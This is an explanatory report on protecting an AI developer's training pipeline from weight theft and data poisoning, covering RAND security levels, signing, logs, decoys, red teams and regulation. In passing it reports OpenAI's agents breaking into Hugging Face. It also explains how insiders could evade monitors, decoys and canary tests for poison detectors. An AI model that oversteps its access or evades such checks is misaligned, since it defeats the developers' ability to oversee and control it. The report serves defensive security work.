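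The developer can combine methods. It could score all twelve steps, draw attack graphs for the routes into training code, post-training and checkpoint storage, and estimate probabilities only when an expensive decision depends on them.

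## Protecting the highest-ranked steps and testing the protection

The imaginary developer's list has six steps: training code, the post-training run, checkpoint storage, the evaluation machines, web collection, and filtering code. The FDA divides protections into those that keep an inside attacker away from the product and those that make contamination harder for an attacker who gets there. A training pipeline needs both kinds. Preventing any one person from changing the training code alone lowers that step's access score, and signing checkpoints lowers an attacker's chance of swapping one unnoticed, but neither protection changes the harm score.

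The team keeps the original scores in the assessment, as in the food method, and beside each one writes the score it expects while the protection works. The expected scores are illustrative.

| Step | Main protection | Score it should lower |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Training code and libraries | A second person approves every change | Access for tampering, from 8 to 5 |
| 9. Post-training run | Researchers use the weights through software that won't copy them | Ability to steal, from 8 to 3 |
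| 10. Checkpoint storage | The training software signs each checkpoint as it saves it | Ability to tamper, from 8 to 3 |
| 11. Evaluation machines | Staff delete each copy after testing, and the network caps outgoing traffic | Ability to steal, from 8 to 5 |
| 1. Web collection | A detector looks for poison before the data is mixed | Ability to tamper, from 5 to 3 |
| 3. Filtering code | Two approvals, with separate teams for separate filters | Access for tampering, from 8 to 5 |

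The food rule, eCFR's *Food Defense Measures*, also requires a written explanation of how each protection sufficiently reduces the vulnerability. "We encrypt the weights" would be a poor explanation for the post-training run, because the researchers who might steal the weights work on machines that decrypt them.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Deleting forgotten copies of the weights is the easiest protection. Reducing the number of people with access also lowers the risk. Suppose each of 40 researchers with access has an independent 0.5% chance per year of stealing the weights or losing a login to someone who will. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 18%, compared with 5% if only ten researchers have access.

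Experts disagree about how far a developer can cut the number of people who can read the weights. RAND suggests avoiding much of this dispute by having most researchers run or retrain models through a software interface that never gives them the file. Only the few people who maintain the interface can then read the weights directly. This doesn't work for research that examines the weights themselves. The interface also becomes an obvious target, so RAND recommends keeping its code small and using as little outside software as possible.

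Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists ten controls that protect the weights of its more dangerous models. A second employee has to approve requests for access. Privileged logins expire after an hour, and the systems reject requests from outside approved networks even if the login is valid. Other controls stop staff from saving weights in unapproved cloud storage or running unapproved programs on their devices.

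An approver with dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, and an approved program can still load a malicious library. More importantly, Anthropic says its protections don't cover state programmes that specifically target it or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. At the imaginary developer, protections with the same exclusions wouldn't cover the post-training researchers and storage administrators, who are the attackers its assessment starts from.

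### Limits on outgoing traffic and encryption in use

RAND's experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and not very disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both the protection and the disruption depend largely on the machine. An evaluation machine that sends out 100 megabytes of results a day needs an average of less than 0.01 megabits a second. With a cap ten times higher, a thief would need about five years to send out the full 2-terabyte checkpoint. A public server has to send answers to customers all day, so its cap must be much higher.

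Anthropic enforces its limits on outgoing data in the network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), calls for a physical limit that would still hold if an attacker took over the software. Anything too large for the connection would have to leave on an encrypted drive. The draft acknowledges that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible, because the sites have to exchange large updates throughout the run. Even a very low cap would not stop an attacker from sending out a short file of know-how.

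Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware that the machine's administrator can't read. The hardware has to prove that it is running approved code before it receives the key. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that this was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production.

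Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps two years later. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on the separate main processor, and chip makers' threat models leave out physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to leak the weights. New hardware features take years to develop, so an AI developer that wants them has to negotiate with chip makers well before buying the chips.

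### Signatures, records of origin and logs

A signature lets a machine check that a checkpoint hasn't changed since an approved program saved it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, supports a standard method for signing models, in which software takes a digital fingerprint of each file and signs a list of the fingerprints. The check then fails if anyone alters even a single weight. However, the signature doesn't show whether the model was sound when the program signed it, so a model trained on data that an attacker had poisoned would still pass the check.

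For code, the equivalent is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a set of rules for recording how someone built a piece of software. At level 3, the build system signs the record with a key that engineers' own build steps can't access. This would make it harder to hijack a build, as attackers did with Ultralytics. It wouldn't help if a trusted engineer had put malicious code in the source, because the record would be accurate even though the software was harmful.

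For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and collection time of each page, which model wrote each piece of synthetic text, and every change the developer makes to the data. With these records, a developer who finds one poisoned document can look for others from the same source and work out which models trained on them.

A complete record of training would take up far too much space. If a pre-training run updated the imaginary model 500,000 times, saving the 2 terabytes of weights after each update would take a million terabytes. Saving a 32-byte fingerprint of each version would take only 16 megabytes, but the fingerprints couldn't prove that an update was legitimate. To check that, someone would have to repeat the update and get the same result, and large training runs don't normally repeat exactly. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training runs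 that repeat exactly.

Checking a finished model is easier. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by October 2026 the company had built a prototype that checks whether its servers' answers come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all the text its models send through its internal systems. The signatures have already caught one very rare, harmless fault. This is some evidence that the check works on live traffic, but it doesn't show whether the check would catch an attacker who was trying to avoid it.

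Logs need protection from the people whose actions they record. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting an entry leaves a fingerprint that doesn't match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate the fingerprints, so someone else should regularly receive a copy of the latest one. Logs also need to be checked for suspicious activity. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI systems.

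### RAND's five security levels

A developer can compare its protections with RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level should stop the grade of attacker with the same number, and it includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access controls and logs, frequent software updates, a second proof of identity at login |
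| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, records of all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central weight storage, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, decoys |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, SLSA level 3 for all software |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone |

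At SL3, RAND assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected access, so a single barrier isn't enough. It asks for two independent layers of security at this level, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently missed one attack in five, two layers would miss 4% of attacks and eight would miss fewer than three in a million, but this benefit disappears if one administrator's login opens all eight.

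RAND wrote these levels for theft of weights, so a developer could meet SL3 and still train on poisoned data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have added five matching levels for know-how. They think developers can probably start on the first three now, while the top two would change how the whole organisation works. A company can choose different levels for each, perhaps level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques.

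The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also covers tampering. It places the weights in enclaves, closed areas of an isolated network where machines run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Developers hold outside data in a separate area while software and people check it for poisoning. According to the draft, the best available checks can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. The draft is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they start now on the buildings and hardware that take longest.

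In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In August 2026, RAND said in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* that developers could build SL5 facilities with proven technology. The later report covers specialised data centres that run finished models, for uses such as national security. Training is harder to isolate because it needs new data, frequent code changes and many researchers, so the later finding doesn't extend to most of the hypothetical developer's listed steps.

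### Where leading developers stand

No public audit has assigned a security level to any leading developer. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts them at roughly SL3 and notes that Anthropic has some SL4 measures, such as its list of approved programs. The assessments that the Financial Times reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

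The three estimates are fairly consistent, but all are informal or anonymous, and they may draw on the same circle of experts. Anthropic's February statement is better evidence. RAND's SL3 requires protection against insiders, and the statement excluded the insiders with the most access, so by that definition Anthropic was short of SL3 in February.

A single security level can also hide basic mistakes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. A wrong setting revealed the unreleased model Mythos Preview, staff accidentally published a product's source code, and an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Expensive protections at SL4 wouldn't make up for mistakes like these.

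### The price of tighter security

OpenAI's shared code repository helped staff build on one another's work, but it also gave a thief a lot to find in one place. The Indian Express reports that the repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Three people familiar with the company said that it hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools. These tools included the sandboxes for testing new models, which staff often modified.

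Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. OpenAI replies that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories.

OpenAI strengthened its security that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in a real cyberattack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it restricted network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’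 Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

More than 250 people examined hundreds of systems in an internal "code red", according to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*. The company now retests each repair independently after installing it. These measures show that a leading developer can slow down for security when it is alarmed enough. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether the measures have made the repository or the training pipeline much harder to attack.

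Thiergart argued in 2025 that strict government-style compartments, in which people see only what their own task requires, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She said official clearances are too slow and the companies depend heavily on foreign staff. In May 2026, Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It hasn't published the results, which would be more useful than further argument.

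The productivity lost to compartments would depend on how many people they cover. If they made each person covered 5% less productive, covering the imaginary developer's whole staff would lose the work of 30 full-time employees, while covering only the 60 people who work on post-training and filtering would lose the work of three. This difference is a strong reason to start with the listed steps rather than the whole company. People at those steps could still discuss published research freely, but they wouldn't see one another's filter rules or training recipes unless their work required it.

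### Keeping each protection working

The food rule requires a factory, where appropriate, to monitor each protection, correct failures, and verify that both the monitoring and the protection work. Of these tasks, FDA's 2019 draft guidance covers only monitoring, but a February 2020 draft supplement adds corrective actions and verification. The developer can apply the same tasks to its own protections.

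| Protection | Monitoring | Corrective action | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second approver for code | Count changes that lack a second approval | Undo them and close the gap | A tester submits a harmless bad change |
| Deleting test copies | Scan machines for large files every day | Delete the copy and find the job that made it | A tester hides a dummy file of the same size |
| Cap on outgoing traffic | Alert staff when traffic nears the cap | Cut the connection and check where the data went | A tester tries to send out random data |
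| Signed checkpoints | Log every file that fails the check | Return to the last signed copy and investigate | A tester alters one number in a copy |
| Poison detector | Track the share of pages it rejects | Hold new data until it works again | A tester plants harmless markers |

Corrective action has to make the failure less likely to recur. If the scan finds a forgotten checkpoint and an engineer only deletes it, the same evaluation job may create another one the next day.

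The rule sometimes lets a factory keep only exception records, which note when a protection fails. This is risky for software because an attacker who switches off the monitoring leaves the same empty record as a month without failures. The developer's monitoring programs should therefore record every run, even those that find no failure.

### How often to repeat the assessment

A food maker must reanalyse its whole plan at least every three years. It must also reanalyse the affected part after a significant change, after learning of a new vulnerability or when a protection isn't working properly. Food Safety Magazine says that industry practice is to review food-safety plans at least once a year, and that US rules for juice and seafood require this.

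Three years between reviews is far too long for a pipeline that changes every month. A weakness that appears at a random time between two reviews goes unexamined for half the interval on average. That is about six weeks on a quarterly schedule but 18 months on a three-year one, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. A complete reassessment every month would be too much work, and tired assessors would probably start copying the previous month's scores.

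A reasonable compromise would be to rescore the six listed steps every quarter, and all twelve once a year and before each large pre-training run. Engineers would also answer a few questions before adding a supplier, a copy of the weights or a permission. The food rule likewise requires factories to finish the new analysis before a change takes effect.

Anthropic's recent experience supports both regular reviews and reviews after bad news. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's February risk report had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate model answers. In April, an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. They had this access for several weeks. Anthropic later corrected its February estimate of the risk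 from "very low" to "low". Annual reviews alone might have left the platforms out of the threat model until the following year.

### Red teams, decoys and rehearsed recovery

A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. For SL3, RAND calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the design and code and permission to act as an insider. SL4 adds repeated attempts to steal the weights. Banerjee and Aarne propose that US intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure while private companies try to poison their models, so the tests would cover tampering as well as theft.

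A developer learns much less when a red team fails to get in than when it succeeds and exposes a real weakness, because the team may have had only two weeks or orders to stay away from production systems. Staff may also behave more carefully if they know about the test. The developer should therefore report what the team was allowed to try along with the result.

AI makes frequent testing easier by making each test faster. Anthropic built an automated red team and compared it with human testers at getting past filters that block questions about biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. The tests covered only filters on a finished model, so they aren't evidence that the system could find a vulnerability in checkpoint storage. Outsiders should also test the protections, since staff may have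 designed the automated attacker around weaknesses they already know.

Decoy files, which RAND lists among its SL3 measures, catch people who open files they have no reason to open. The imaginary developer could create several files that look like unreleased checkpoints but contain random numbers. No legitimate work involves opening them, so any attempt to do so warrants investigation. If a thief opens three files at random from a collection of 50 real checkpoints and five decoys, the chance of opening at least one decoy is 25%. If the developer has already deleted 40 of the real checkpoints, the chance rises to 74%.

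An insider who knows which checkpoints are real won't choose at random. Backup software may also open every file and cause so many false alarms that staff start to ignore them. Decoys are therefore best at catching outsiders with stolen logins, who don't yet know the system.

A recovery rehearsal tests whether the team can return to a clean checkpoint after tampering. The team has to find the last version it trusts, restore it without using any suspect logins, and continue training. The result often depends on how precisely the team can date the break-in. Suppose the developer discovers tampering on day 60 of a run on 10,000 chips, at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, or $480,000 a day. If the team can prove from its logs that the attacker first got in on day 50, it loses ten days of work, worth $4.8 million. If it can prove only that the attacker got in after day 20, it loses 40 days, worth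 $19.2 million.

In *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that the cost of idle chips complicates decisions about containing an attack. A manager may be tempted to keep a suspect run going until the evidence is conclusive. The developer should decide in advance who can stop a run, and the rehearsal should include actually stopping one. It should also include a backup that turns out to be infected, because a team that always practises with a clean backup won't learn how to check one.

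### Planting harmless markers

To test the poison detector, the team can plant documents that the detector should flag but that would do no harm if the model learned them. Banerjee and Aarne call this canary testing. It also tests the data records, because the team can check whether the records lead to every planted document the detector missed. The team then removes those documents before training.

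Suppose the team plants 20 markers and the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches all 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%

A detector that works as intended will therefore miss at least one marker in 88% of tests. If the team treats every miss as a sign of sabotage, it will soon stop taking the test seriously. It could instead investigate only when the detector catches 15 or fewer markers. A detector that works as intended would do that badly about 4% of the time, or once every two years if the team ran the test monthly. If someone had weakened the detector so that it caught only 60% of markers, the test would reveal this 95% of the time.

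A detector that catches only 86% of markers would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time, so a perfect result doesn't prove that the detector is perfect. This calculation also assumes that the detector catches or misses each marker independently. If the tester makes all 20 from the same template, the detector may catch all or none of them, which makes the test little better than one with a single marker.

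Testing with markers doesn't show whether the detector would catch kinds of poison that the tester hasn't thought of, such as the disguised examples in *Phantom Transfer*. An engineer who knows the markers could also weaken the detector while making sure it still catches them, so someone outside the filtering team should write new markers for each test and keep them secret.

Markers can help the team interpret a check that never finds anything. Anthropic used to review samples of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with its constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. It stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that other checks hadn't already caught. The data may have been clean, or the review may have missed problems. Planting a few bad examples before the review would help the team tell which.

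### What outside rules require

California and New York both require large AI developers to publish a safety framework, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly covers tampering as well as theft, because developers have to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. But they have to report theft or modification of the weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so they might never have to report a theft with no visible consequences. Poisoned web text doesn't fit the wording on unauthorised modification well, because the developer's own authorised training run changes the weights.

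New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The act draws heavily on California's law, so it probably handles poisoned data no better. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, would count the theft or malicious modification of weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

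The main security commitment in the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI concerns unauthorised access, release and theft, so the code too puts more weight on keeping models secret than on protecting them from tampering. A sample framework for developers by METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, asks for security that meets at least the goals of SL3. METR says a later version marks which parts come from SB 53 and which go beyond it.

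A published safety framework may commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the frameworks of twelve developers and found many promises too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers in every area would score 54% in the review, three times the median.

US federal oversight is also mostly voluntary. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a reported 30-day government review, during which developers would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log all access in detail. These logs could help expose theft or a late change to the weights, but not data poisoning that happened months earlier.

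In December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards appear, outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors will have to look for tampering.

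They can build on existing work. The programme for a July NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a government framework for data-centre security. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published the same month, examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. An audit based only on RAND's original levels would check whether a thief could copy the imaginary developer's weights, but it could leave out web collection.
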